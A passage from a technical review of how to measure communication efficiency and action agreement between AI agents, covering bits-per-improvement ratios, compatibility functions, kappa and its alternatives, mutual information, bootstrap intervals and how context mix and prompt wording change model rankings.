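The DIB figure of 3.5 is also hard to interpret without the success rate used for comparison, because very different findings could produce it. If it refers to the same task and data as the 58% overhead, the agentic system's improvement in success was about twice that of semantic communication (3.5 × 0.58). Given 92% success for the agentic system, semantic communication would have succeeded about 45% of the time if the comparison rate was zero, and about 71% if it was 50%.

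### Impact per bit when there are few messages

DIB becomes unreliable as the amount of data approaches zero. The table compares four hypothetical systems for robots that succeed at 50% of lifts without messages. The last column subtracts 0.01 percentage points per bit from the improvement.

| System | Bits per lift | Success | DIB | Improvement minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 50% | Undefined | 0 |
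| One-bit signal | 1 | 50.5% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Brief | 10 | 52% | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Detailed | 1,000 | 90% | 0.04 | 30 |

The one-bit signal has the highest DIB even though it is almost useless. For any fixed improvement, however small, DIB grows without limit as the number of bits approaches zero. With no messages at all, DIB is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Dividing by fewer bits also magnifies measurement error, so a chance difference of one point in the success rate changes DIB by 0.001 for the detailed system and by 1 for the one-bit signal.

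The ratio is also misleading when messages do harm. If they lower success by five points, the DIB is −0.5 with 10 bits and −0.005 with 1,000 bits, so the system that sends 100 times as much harmful data gets the better score.

Subtracting a penalty avoids these problems, although somebody has to decide how much to subtract per bit. *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies* used this approach in 1994, with penalties of 1 for each message between simulated agents, 1 for each inference and 0.01 for each retrieval from memory. DIB, by contrast, leaves out the computation needed to predict a receiver's reaction. Seo and colleagues list that computation as an open problem, since the number of models grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

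An evaluator can also report success and data separately. *MindDial* (2023) tested pairs of agents on finding a mutual friend. It divided the success rate by the number of conversational turns but also reported both figures, so readers could tell whether a high ratio came from a high success rate or from few turns.

### What later work has used instead

Other researchers do not appear to have adopted the three indicators. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, March 2026), a survey, says the field still lacks a unified mathematical basis for measuring how information affects a receiving agent's decisions. *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network* (Duan, July 2026) calls for networks to measure task completion, the preservation of intent and semantic fidelity. None of those measures compares one agent's action with another's.

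*Collective Emergent Alignment* (October 2026) gives a formula for aligned reasoning, but applies it to what agents write. A language model estimates how strongly each statement in an agent's answer implies, and is implied by, each statement in a fixed reference list. An agent's score is the average of its best matches for the reference statements, and the overall score is the average across agents. For example, an agent whose best matches for three reference statements are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.6. The paper also compares agents that interact with agents that only refine their own answers, which Seo and colleagues' test did not do. A good score does not guarantee good actions. In a trial described in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an agent's spatial reasoning in words did not lead it to move in the right direction.

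Akram, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Belief Synchronization for Semantic Communication in AI-Native 6G Networks*, simulated agents that send an update only when their beliefs change. A server translates each update for agents with different internal representations. Over ten runs, the average error was 0.123, with a standard deviation of 0.013. When only agents of the same type could update each other, the error was 0.385 for the same traffic. Sending entire models almost eliminated the error but took nearly 1,500 times as much data. They report error and traffic separately, so an engineer can decide whether the smaller error justifies the extra data. They measured only beliefs, in a simplified world represented by a list of numbers.

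Agreement between agents' beliefs is not always desirable. In *Agents That Model Agents*, which shares an author with Seo and colleagues' article, Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026) simulated five language-model agents managing part of a mobile network. So many devices reconnected at once that they blocked the control channels, and data traffic fell. Four agents took the fall to mean that the network was idle, and only the agent trained on such events interpreted it correctly. A filter that gave peers less weight the more they diverged ranked the correct agent last. Chergui and colleagues instead divided each agent's stated confidence by how far its report departed from what an agent with its data should have reported, which ranked the correct agent first. The simulation shows that the four mistaken agents could have had a high MBS, but not how common the problem is, because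 the researchers designed the scenario to have a mistaken majority.

*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of selective silence. In most of its simulated search-and-rescue missions, six agents looked for eight survivors. An agent sent a message only if the message's estimated value to the team outweighed the resources needed to deliver it. Rezazadeh and colleagues compared this method with the most economical of 38 periodic schedules that met the same target for mission time or survivors saved. They fixed the settings in advance and ran 100 new missions in each of six conditions. The periodic schedules used 1.2 to 8.5 times as much of the radio channel as the selective method, and the confidence intervals favoured the selective method in all six conditions.

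This supports Seo and colleagues' claim that agents can send much less without doing worse. The case for predicting teammates' reactions is weaker. At equal channel use, missions were significantly faster in seven of ten comparisons when messages were valued by their predicted effect on teammates' decisions rather than by the change in shared beliefs. This favours a trigger based on actions over one based on beliefs. But Rezazadeh and colleagues did about as well by valuing messages by their length or the age of their information. Prediction was significantly better in only one of these fifteen comparisons, and that difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. One reason may be that a single message changed a teammate's next target in only 6–12% of the decisions they sampled.

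Most of these agents used the same planning rule, so a sender had little difference in policy to predict. Rezazadeh and colleagues also tried teams in which small language models controlled half the agents, and again found no significant advantage for prediction, although each model chose only from five prepared targets. In two-agent teams, the selective method took about 25 seconds longer to complete a search than regular updates.

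## How is agreement between actions calculated?

Seo and colleagues scored how similar two agents' actions were but gave no formula for similarity. To write one, an evaluator must first decide whether the agents should take the same action or complementary ones. Two robots lifting a table together should usually raise their ends at the same speed. But two household robots that reach for the same cup make the same choice and get in each other's way.

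### Matching and compatibility

A *compatibility function* takes two actions and a context and returns a value from 0 to 1:

$$c(a_1, a_2, x) \in [0, 1]$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agents' actions and $x$ is the context. A value of 1 means that the actions fit together as well as any pair could in that context, and 0 means that they fit as badly as any pair could. The overall score is the average over $N$ decision points:

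$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c(a_{1,t},\, a_{2,t},\, x_t)$$

*Matching* is the special case in which $c$ is 1 when the two actions are identical and 0 otherwise, whatever the context.

Suppose two robots meet 100 times at a junction wide enough for only one. In 90 meetings one goes and the other waits, and in the remaining ten both wait. If success means one robot gets through without delay, the success rate is 90%, but the robots choose the same action in only 10% of meetings, all of them failures. A function that scores each meeting 1 if one robot goes and the other waits, and 0 otherwise, gives an average of 0.90.

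That function treats two waiting robots and two colliding robots as equally bad, so an evaluator may want values in between. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system that could provide them. The researchers recorded 3,456 simulated crossings in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for time spent changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. A collision reset both scores to zero, then subtracted 100 points from the vehicle's score and 150 from the pedestrian's. The researchers used the combined score to measure interaction quality. In the best crossings, one player kept a steady speed and let the other accelerate through.

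Combined scores run from −250 for a collision to 150, so adding 250 and dividing by 400 converts them to values from 0 to 1. A hesitant crossing with a combined score of 60 becomes 0.78. Yang and colleagues sorted the crossings without a collision into three equal bands and put collisions in a separate category. An evaluator could give these four groups the values 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The two scales can rank systems differently. Suppose one pair always crosses hesitantly, with a combined score of 60 that falls in the lowest band, while another crosses perfectly seven times in ten and collides the other three times. The hesitant pair gets 0.78 on the first scale and 0.33 on the second, while the other pair gets 0.70 on both. The second scale therefore ranks the pair that collides higher, although hardly anyone would prefer it. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, so the evaluator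 needs to get the spacing between outcomes right as well.

The people responsible for the outcome should set the compatibility function before the test. At a junction, this means the site operator, with advice from engineers who know what each robot can do. A developer who sets it alone could define compatibility as whatever its own agent expects of others. To check the definition, two people who know the task can separately score a sample of action pairs. If their scores differ, the definition is probably too vague. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, similarly says that low agreement between people who label text can be a sign of unclear instructions.

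### Counting matches

If matching is the right criterion, the simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of decisions in which the two actions are identical:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of matches}}{N}$$

This calculation assumes that both agents choose from the same list of actions and that every decision matters equally. James considers it a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability when one category is much more common than the others.

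The *coordination index* suits a group of agents that each choose separately from the same $m$ options. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used it to study models that could not communicate. If $n_j$ of the $n$ agents choose option $j$, the index is

$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The agreement index is the probability that two agents picked at random from the group made the same choice. If ten robots choose among five meeting points and split 6, 3 and 1, with two points unused, the index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0)/(10×9) = 0.40.

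Two robots that choose uniformly at random among five points match one time in five. The *normalised coordination index* therefore multiplies the index by the number of options:

$$NCI = m \times CI$$

The score averages 1 under uniform random choice. The ten robots score 2.0, so they match twice as often as random choosers would. The maximum is $m$, the number of options, so scores are hard to compare between tasks. A score of 2.0 is perfect with two options, but with five it means that pairs match only 40% of the time. A score above 1 is also not evidence of communication, since the models that Aharon and colleagues tested often exceeded 1 without communicating.

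The index also assumes that the agents are interchangeable. Suppose five robots from one manufacturer all choose the north door and five from another all choose the south door. The index is (20 + 20)/90 = 0.44, and the normalised version is 0.89, close to the level for random choice. But a pair with one robot from each manufacturer never matches. For heterogeneous agents, the evaluator should draw one agent from each type, which gives

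$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_A(j)\,p_B(j)$$

where $p_A(j)$ and $p_B(j)$ are the shares of each type that choose option $j$. Here the result is 0, which correctly describes the mixed pairs.

### Correcting for chance

Two agents that both favour one action will often match even if neither takes any account of the other. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares raw agreement with the rate expected from such habits:

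$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_a p_1(a)\,p_2(a)$$

Here $p_1(a)$ is the share of decisions in which agent 1 chose action $a$, and $p_2(a)$ is the same for agent 2. A kappa of 1 means the agents always matched, and 0 means they matched as often as they would by choosing independently at their own usual rates. The standard version applies to two agents and weights every mismatch equally.

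Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa has a simple interpretation when the sender and receiver choose each action at the same rate as each other. If the receiver copies the sender's action with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently at those same rates, kappa equals the probability of copying. For example, a receiver that copies 60% of the time would produce a kappa of 0.6, although other processes could produce the same value. If the two agents' rates differ, kappa cannot reach 1 and no longer has this interpretation.

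*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between the two agents' actions at each decision, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two actions drawn at random from the whole record. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance. For unordered actions, the distance is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. Alpha also works with ordered actions, more than two agents and missing decisions. But it pools all the agents' actions to calculate $D_e$, so it doesn't account for differences in how often each agent takes each action.

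Suppose two vehicles make 100 paired decisions about whether to slow down or speed up:

| | Vehicle 2 slows down | Vehicle 2 speeds up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 slows down | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Vehicle 1 speeds up | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.90. Each vehicle slows down 95% of the time, so the expected agreement is

$$P_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

and kappa is

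$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

The vehicles match 90% of the time, yet they do slightly worse than chance. Alpha is also about −0.05.

An evaluator can apply the same correction to compatibility by replacing matches with values of $c$. In a single type of context this gives

$$\kappa_c = \frac{\bar{C} - C_e}{1 - C_e}, \qquad C_e = \sum_{a,b} p_1(a)\,p_2(b)\,c(a,b)$$

This has the same form as *weighted kappa*, which gives partial credit for near matches. Suppose each robot goes first in 45 of the 90 successful meetings at the junction. Each then goes 45% of the time and waits 55%, so $C_e$ is 0.495 and $\kappa_c$ is 0.80. Ordinary kappa, which counts only matching actions as agreement, is −0.82 for the same meetings.

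But suppose robot 1 always has priority. It goes in 90 meetings and wrongly waits in ten, while robot 2 waits in all 100. The success rate is still 90%, but $C_e$ is also 0.90, so $\kappa_c$ is 0. If robot 1 always went, success would be 100% and $\kappa_c$ would be 0/0, which is undefined. A fixed order of priority is often the best convention available, but chance correction removes all credit for following it because robot 2's choice never varies.

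### Is kappa too harsh when one action dominates?

Statisticians have argued for decades over results like the vehicles' −0.05, which they call the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 AI models on several attributes. They agreed on 13 models for one attribute and all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. The formula gives 0 for the first attribute if one rater gave every model the same score. It cannot give 0 for the second, because with perfect agreement kappa is either 1 or undefined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) handles such a case better by stating that kappa is undefined where every label is the same and reporting other measures.

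Kappa's critics object to how it estimates chance agreement. Kilem Gwet argues in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that $P_e$ is a probability of agreement only if the raters choose independently, and good raters do not. For example, if fog is common and two vehicles both slow down for it, kappa counts most of that agreement as chance, even though the fog caused it.

Gwet's alternative, *AC1*, keeps the same formula but replaces $P_e$. For two actions it is

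$$AC_1 = \frac{P_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of decisions in which the agents chose one of the actions. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and toss a coin for the others, and that an even split between the categories suggests more coin-tossing. For the vehicles, $\pi$ is 0.95. The method estimates that at least one of them guessed in 19% of decisions and that they matched by luck in half of those, so $\gamma$ is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

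Another option sets expected agreement at one half whenever there are two actions, however often the agents use each. The table compares these measures on the vehicles' decisions and on an example from Gwet's chapter in which the two categories are about equally common:

| Measure | Categories about equally common | One action dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | −0.05 |
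| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Fixed baseline of one half | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The choice of correction hardly matters in the first case and changes the conclusion completely in the second.

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng et al., 2022) provides the best experimental evidence against kappa. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they could estimate from the wrong answers how much agreement came from guessing. They combined the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72%, and kappa and alpha each explained 31%. In the sessions where one category accounted for 99% of the items, true reliability averaged 0.56, while kappa averaged 0.04, AC1 0.62 and raw agreement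 0.69.

Krippendorff defends alpha by arguing that data with little variation contain too little information to show whether raters are reliable. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, reply that the paradox persists even in data that pass Krippendorff's own test for adequate information. They also argue that people guess more when a task is hard, so an estimate of chance agreement should rise with difficulty, but alpha's estimate falls.

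There is a good case against AC1 too. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, point out that $\gamma$ is the rate at which two independent raters who use the categories at the same rates would disagree. AC1 can therefore be high even when the raters' choices are unrelated. Two vehicles that each slow down 95% of the time, independently of each other, would have an AC1 of about 0.90. Vach and Gerke also give an example in which two raters each use the same category 90% of the time and agree in 80% of cases. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

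The two vehicles each sped up five times in 100 decisions but never at the same time, so they disagreed ten times, the most possible with those counts. If speeding up was the response to an emergency that both needed to escape, they failed to act together every time. Kappa reflects this failure, but AC1 does not. If they only needed to slow down together, however, they did so in 90 of the 100 decisions, and a kappa of −0.05 describes their coordination poorly.

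For decision alignment, raw agreement or average compatibility should be the main score, because avoiding a collision is a success even when the agents do it through shared habits. Kappa is useful for separately checking whether their choices are linked beyond those habits. The results of Zhao and colleagues do not settle which correction is best for agents, since their method relies on a correct answer that both raters are trying to find, whereas at the junction either robot may go first.

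Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance, so that they can't pick whichever looks best afterwards. They recommend reporting it with raw agreement, how common each category was, and at least one alternative coefficient. They also recommend examining agreement on each category separately. One way is to divide twice the number of times both agents chose an action by the total number of times the agents chose it. The vehicles score 180/190, or 0.95, for slowing down and 0/10 for speeding up, and these two scores are more informative than any single coefficient.

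When decisions have right answers, an evaluator can also measure agreement on mistakes alone. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) calculates kappa over only the cases that both systems get wrong. This distinguishes systems that make the same mistakes from systems that agree mainly because both are usually right.

### Distances, probabilities and payoffs

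Speeds, forces and positions vary continuously, so exact matches are rare. If two numerical actions should be equal, the evaluator can reduce compatibility as the gap grows:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|a_1 - a_2|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest gap that makes the actions wholly incompatible. If $\tau$ is 20 km/h, two vehicles in a convoy that differ by 5 km/h score 0.75.

Other tasks require actions that add up to a target. Suppose two robots pull a cart that needs a total force of 100 newtons. If they pull with 70 and 30 newtons, they meet the target exactly, even though their forces differ by 40. Two equal pulls of 60 newtons would exceed it by 20. The distance should therefore be the difference between the total and the target.

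Correlation is a poor substitute for distance. If one vehicle drives at 20, 30 and 40 km/h while the other drives at 30, 40 and 50, their speeds are perfectly correlated but always differ by 10. James recommends against treating correlation as agreement for this reason, and describes the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which also takes differences in average and spread into account:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{12}}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2)^2}$$

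Here $s_{12}$ is the covariance of the two series, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are their variances, and $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_2$ are their averages. For these vehicles, the formula gives 0.57.

When an evaluator can see the probabilities behind an agent's choices, or can estimate them from many runs in the same context, it is possible to compare whole policies. One measure is the *total variation distance*:

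$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_1(a) - \pi_2(a)\right|$$

If one robot would step back with probability 0.9 and push with probability 0.1, and another would step back with probability 0.6 and push with probability 0.4, the distance between their action probabilities is 0.3. Kullback–Leibler divergence is better known but less convenient here, because it can become infinite when one agent never takes an action that the other sometimes takes.

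Such distances show whether two agents would respond alike to the same message, but not whether their actions will fit together. Two agents that each toss a fair coin between left and right have a distance of 0 and match only half the time. One robot that always goes and another that always waits have the maximum distance, 1, and never clash at the junction. To predict compatibility from probabilities, the evaluator has to average $c$ over all the pairs of actions:

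$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \sum_{a,b} \pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(b)\,c(a,b,x)$$

This calculation assumes that the agents choose independently once the context and messages are fixed. Two models can choose the same answer with very different degrees of confidence, so *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also uses probabilities in its chance-adjusted measure of similarity between models.

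*Joint regret* is the shortfall from the best joint action. With $R(x, \mathbf{a})$ as the team's expected reward for joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in context $x$, it is

$$\Delta(x, \mathbf{a}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}'} R(x, \mathbf{a}') - R(x, \mathbf{a})$$

Dividing joint regret by the largest possible regret in that context and subtracting the result from 1 gives a compatibility function. Joint regret uses expected reward, so bad luck, such as a slipped grip, does not increase it. But it requires a payoff for every joint action, which evaluators rarely have outside games and simulations.

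Aharon and colleagues used a related measure in a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players, without communicating, each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. For a disc worth 3, the pair gains 3 points in total by agreeing and loses 1.2 by disagreeing, so the joint regret of disagreeing is 4.2, compared with 1.4 for a disc worth 1. Raw agreement would count the two disagreements equally. Aharon and colleagues report how often the players missed an agreement and how much payoff they lost.

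The evaluator also has to decide what the agents could have known. In Cat and Dog, removing the wall earns 5 points and a correctly understood signal earns 10, so removing the wall has a regret of 5 in hindsight. But strangers with no shared convention can't expect to earn more than 5, so their regret is 0 when measured against the best plan available to them. Regret in hindsight shows how much a shared convention would be worth, while regret against the best available plan is a fairer judgement of the agents.

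### Which measure suits which task?

| Question about the task | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do two agents choose the same option, such as a meeting place? | Raw agreement | A common list of options |
| Does a whole group tend to choose the same option? | Normalised coordination index | Interchangeable agents |
| Do the agents take roles that fit, such as going and waiting? | Average compatibility | A value for every pair of actions in each context |
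| Are their choices linked beyond each agent's habits? | Kappa, or its version for compatibility | Enough examples of each action |
| Are numerical actions close, or do they add up correctly? | A distance from the other action or from the target | A tolerance |
| Would two agents respond alike to the same message? | Total variation distance | Action probabilities, or many repeated runs |
| How costly are the clashes? | Joint regret | A payoff for every joint action |

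### Estimating the uncertainty

Evaluators often use the *bootstrap* to estimate a margin of error for these scores. They draw a new sample of the same size from the recorded decisions, with replacement, and recalculate the score. They repeat this thousands of times and use the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues used the bootstrap for kappa and found wide intervals. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 decisions.

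Resampling can't account for events that are missing from the data. The two vehicles never sped up together, so no resample will contain a case in which they did, and the interval will be misleadingly narrow. Even with no such case in 100 independent decisions, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If the vehicles had sped up together in three of the 90 decisions where both slowed down, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.32.

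Resampling single decisions also assumes that they are independent, and agents' decisions usually aren't. Decisions within an *episode*, meaning one run of a task from start to finish, share a situation and a history, and all the episodes of one pair share the same two policies. A rough correction divides the number of decisions by the *design effect*:

$$1 + (k - 1)r$$

Here $k$ is the number of decisions per episode and $r$ is the correlation between decisions in the same episode. Suppose an evaluator records 20 episodes of 50 decisions each and finds 90% agreement. If all 1,000 decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If $r$ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 decisions give only as much precision as about 93 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 6 points.

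The bootstrap can allow for this if the evaluator resamples whole groups:

1. Draw pairs of agents at random, with replacement.
2. For each pair drawn, draw from its episodes in the same way, and keep every decision within an episode together.
3. Recalculate the score, including the expected agreement if there is a chance correction.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

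Running more episodes does not make up for testing too few pairs of agents, because scores can differ widely between pairs. One pair may score 10 and the next −10, as in Hu and colleagues' test on Cat and Dog. A thousand games with one such pair would measure that pair's score very precisely but give almost no information about how the next pair would do.

Pairs that share an agent aren't independent either. Five models form ten different pairs, but one unusual model affects four of them. Resampling models instead of pairs accounts for this, although any confidence interval based on only five models is rough. The evaluator should also publish every pair's score.

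Standard software may not give a valid confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used formula for the statistic's uncertainty is unsuitable for confidence intervals. Packages including SPSS had implemented this formula.

To compare two conditions, such as runs with and without messages, the evaluator should bootstrap the difference between their scores. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, a study of speech errors, drew 5,000 pairs of samples from two experimental conditions and calculated the difference in listeners' agreement (AC1) for each pair. If the same starting situations appear in both conditions, as they can with agents, each resample should keep the two runs of a situation together. This removes variation caused by some situations being harder than others,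 and usually gives a narrower interval for the difference.

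## How much does the score depend on the context?

Agents' recorded decisions usually come from many different situations. If an evaluator pools these decisions, two agents that coordinate perfectly in every situation can still score zero.

### Pooled and conditional scores

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, give an example involving a metric called *instantaneous coordination*. Its purpose is to detect *positive listening*, which means that a receiver's behaviour changes because of the message it received. The metric applies Shannon's measure of what a channel conveys, now called *mutual information*, to one agent's message $M$ and the other agent's next action $A$:

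$$I(M;A) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

The evaluator estimates these probabilities by counting how often each action follows each message over many games.

In the example, two agents each choose between two actions, and the payoffs change at random from game to game. Agent 1 always announces truthfully which action it will take. Agent 2 sees the payoffs and always chooses the best reply, which is sometimes the announced action and sometimes the other one. Over many games, agent 2 takes the two actions equally often after either message. The expected score is therefore 0, even though agent 2 is using the message.

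The arithmetic is easier with only two contexts. Suppose two robots work in a room with a left door and a right door. In half of the runs there is one heavy crate, and both robots must go to the same door. In the other half there are two light crates, and the robots must go to different doors. Both robots can see the crates. Robot 1 chooses each door equally often and announces its choice truthfully, and robot 2 always responds correctly. In 100 runs, robot 2 goes left or right this often:

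| Robot 1 announces | Heavy crate: left / right | Light crates: left / right | All runs: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 25 / 0 | 0 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| "Right" | 0 / 25 | 25 / 0 | 25 / 25 |

In the pooled data, all four combinations of message and action have a probability of ¼, so the mutual information is

$$4 \times \tfrac14 \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 0 \text{ bits}$$

Within either context, only two combinations occur, each with a probability of ½:

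$$2 \times \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The *conditional mutual information* is the average of these values over the contexts, weighted by how common each context is:

$$I(M;A \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\, I(M;A \mid X = x)$$

In this example, the score conditioned on crate weight is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if 90% of the runs had a heavy crate, but the pooled score would rise from 0 to 0.53 bits even if the robots' policies stayed the same.

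Mutual information measures whether the action depends on the message, and not whether the action is right. A robot that always goes to the announced door would fail every time there are light crates. Yet two of the pooled measures prefer it to the robot that always responds correctly:

| Measure | Always responds correctly | Always copies |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mutual information | 0 bits | 1 bit |
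| Conditional mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Pooled kappa | 0 | 1 |
| Average compatibility | 1 | 0.5 |

Average compatibility ranks the two robots correctly because the compatibility function scores each decision in its context. An evaluator who corrects the average for chance should also compute the expected compatibility separately for each context.

Pooling contexts can create an apparent link as well as hide a real one. Suppose it is foggy half the time, one vehicle correctly broadcasts "fog" or "clear", and another slows down whenever it sees fog. The pooled mutual information between the broadcast and the second vehicle's action is 1 bit, even if the second vehicle's radio is broken. Within each type of weather, it is 0.

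### Which system comes first?

Average compatibility, like RAS, depends on how common each context is in the test. The invented figures in this table show how the mix can also reverse a ranking:

| Invented example | Convoy (match speeds) | Junction (one goes, one waits) | Overall, 80% convoy | Overall, 20% convoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| System B | 80% | 85% | 81% | 84% |

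System A comes first only if convoys make up more than 62.5% of the decisions. An operator who expects 70% to 90% convoys needs to check only those two percentages, because the overall scores change in a straight line between them. System A leads by 3 points at 70% and by 11 at 90%, so it is the better choice throughout that range.

The mix of questions in a test can change whether people or models score higher. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and 16 language models named such things as a city or a colour. The instructions rewarded giving the same answer as a partner in one condition and a different answer in another, and partners could not exchange messages. People matched 31% of the time when matching was rewarded, and differed 96% of the time when differing was rewarded. Models paired with their own copies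 averaged 72% and 73% respectively. The models would therefore score higher on a test in which more than about 36% of the questions rewarded matching, and people would score higher on a test with fewer.

The models also differed. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 92% of the time when they should have matched and 93% when they should have differed. For copies of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding rates were 75% and 11%. Gemma would rank above DeepSeek only if at least 83% of the questions rewarded matching. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports Gemma's weakness in other models, using games with explicit payoffs. Several smaller models did well when two copies needed to choose the same action, but came close to the worst possible outcome when they needed to choose different ones.

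If one system has higher average compatibility than another in every context, it also has the higher overall average under any mix of contexts, as long as both systems face the same mix. Some measures lack this property. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) uses AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, to compare 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another on each of four sets of questions but lost on some mixture of the four. This can happen because AUROC on a mixture also compares cases from different sets, so the results within each set don't determine the overall result. Pooled kappa has a similar problem because its expected agreement is calculated from the whole record.

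Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend justifying the range of possible mixes without relying on the results. Their audit has three possible verdicts: a ranking holds throughout the range, it reverses, or the evidence is insufficient. Evaluators of agents could use the same verdicts.

Some changes of mix have little effect. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored individual models on halves of five benchmarks, selected to reduce differences that favoured particular model families. Only 2.5–4.2% of the comparisons between families reversed. In four of the benchmarks, the extra sensitivity was mostly among nearly tied models. Large reversals are more likely when contexts require opposite behaviour, such as matching in one and differing in another.

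### The same payoffs in different words

The wording of the instructions is also part of the context. Hayler and colleagues changed the description of Cat and Dog without changing any payoffs, and again asked for each move 100 times.

In one version, Alice's signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". The GPT models took the safe option of removing the wall more often. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often, and Qwen3-14B bailed more often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B bail even more. There is no good reason for any of these changes in behavior, since each version has two signals, two animals and no agreed code.

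Translation could cause a different problem if the partners read the rules in different languages. Suppose both agents follow the rule that "on" stands for whichever animal comes first alphabetically. In English that is the cat, but in German it is the dog, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). The agents would misunderstand each other every time.

Language can also change the ranking of individual models. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compared models in eight languages, and 7 of the 15 pairs changed order depending on the language. For example, GPT-4o beat GPT-5.4 by about 36 points in English and lost to it by about 11 in Spanish.

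The largest change that Hayler and colleagues describe came from telling each model that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. When the animal was a dog, the removal rates for Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think fell from more than 95% to around 50%.

Unlike the new names and the translation, this sentence gives the model relevant information. A copy is more likely than a stranger to share Alice's convention, so signalling may be worth the risk. A model with a consistent convention could therefore stop removing the wall and score 10 in every game. But GPT-5.2 turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn the animal from it. If Bob always guesses, a fall in the removal rate from 75% to 5% cuts the expected score from 3.75 to 0.25.

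Ballestero and colleagues also told models they were facing an identical copy, and found much smaller effects. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2.0 points when they were rewarded for differing, but neither change was statistically significant. One possible reason is that naming a city has no safe option, so the models had nothing to give up by trusting their partner. The models knew they had a partner in both studies, so the contrast suggests that the effect of describing that partner depends on the task.

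Even rewording the same information can change how models behave. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a percentage describing how similar they were to their partner. Some models cooperated significantly less often when the text presented the comparison as a measure of difference instead of similarity.

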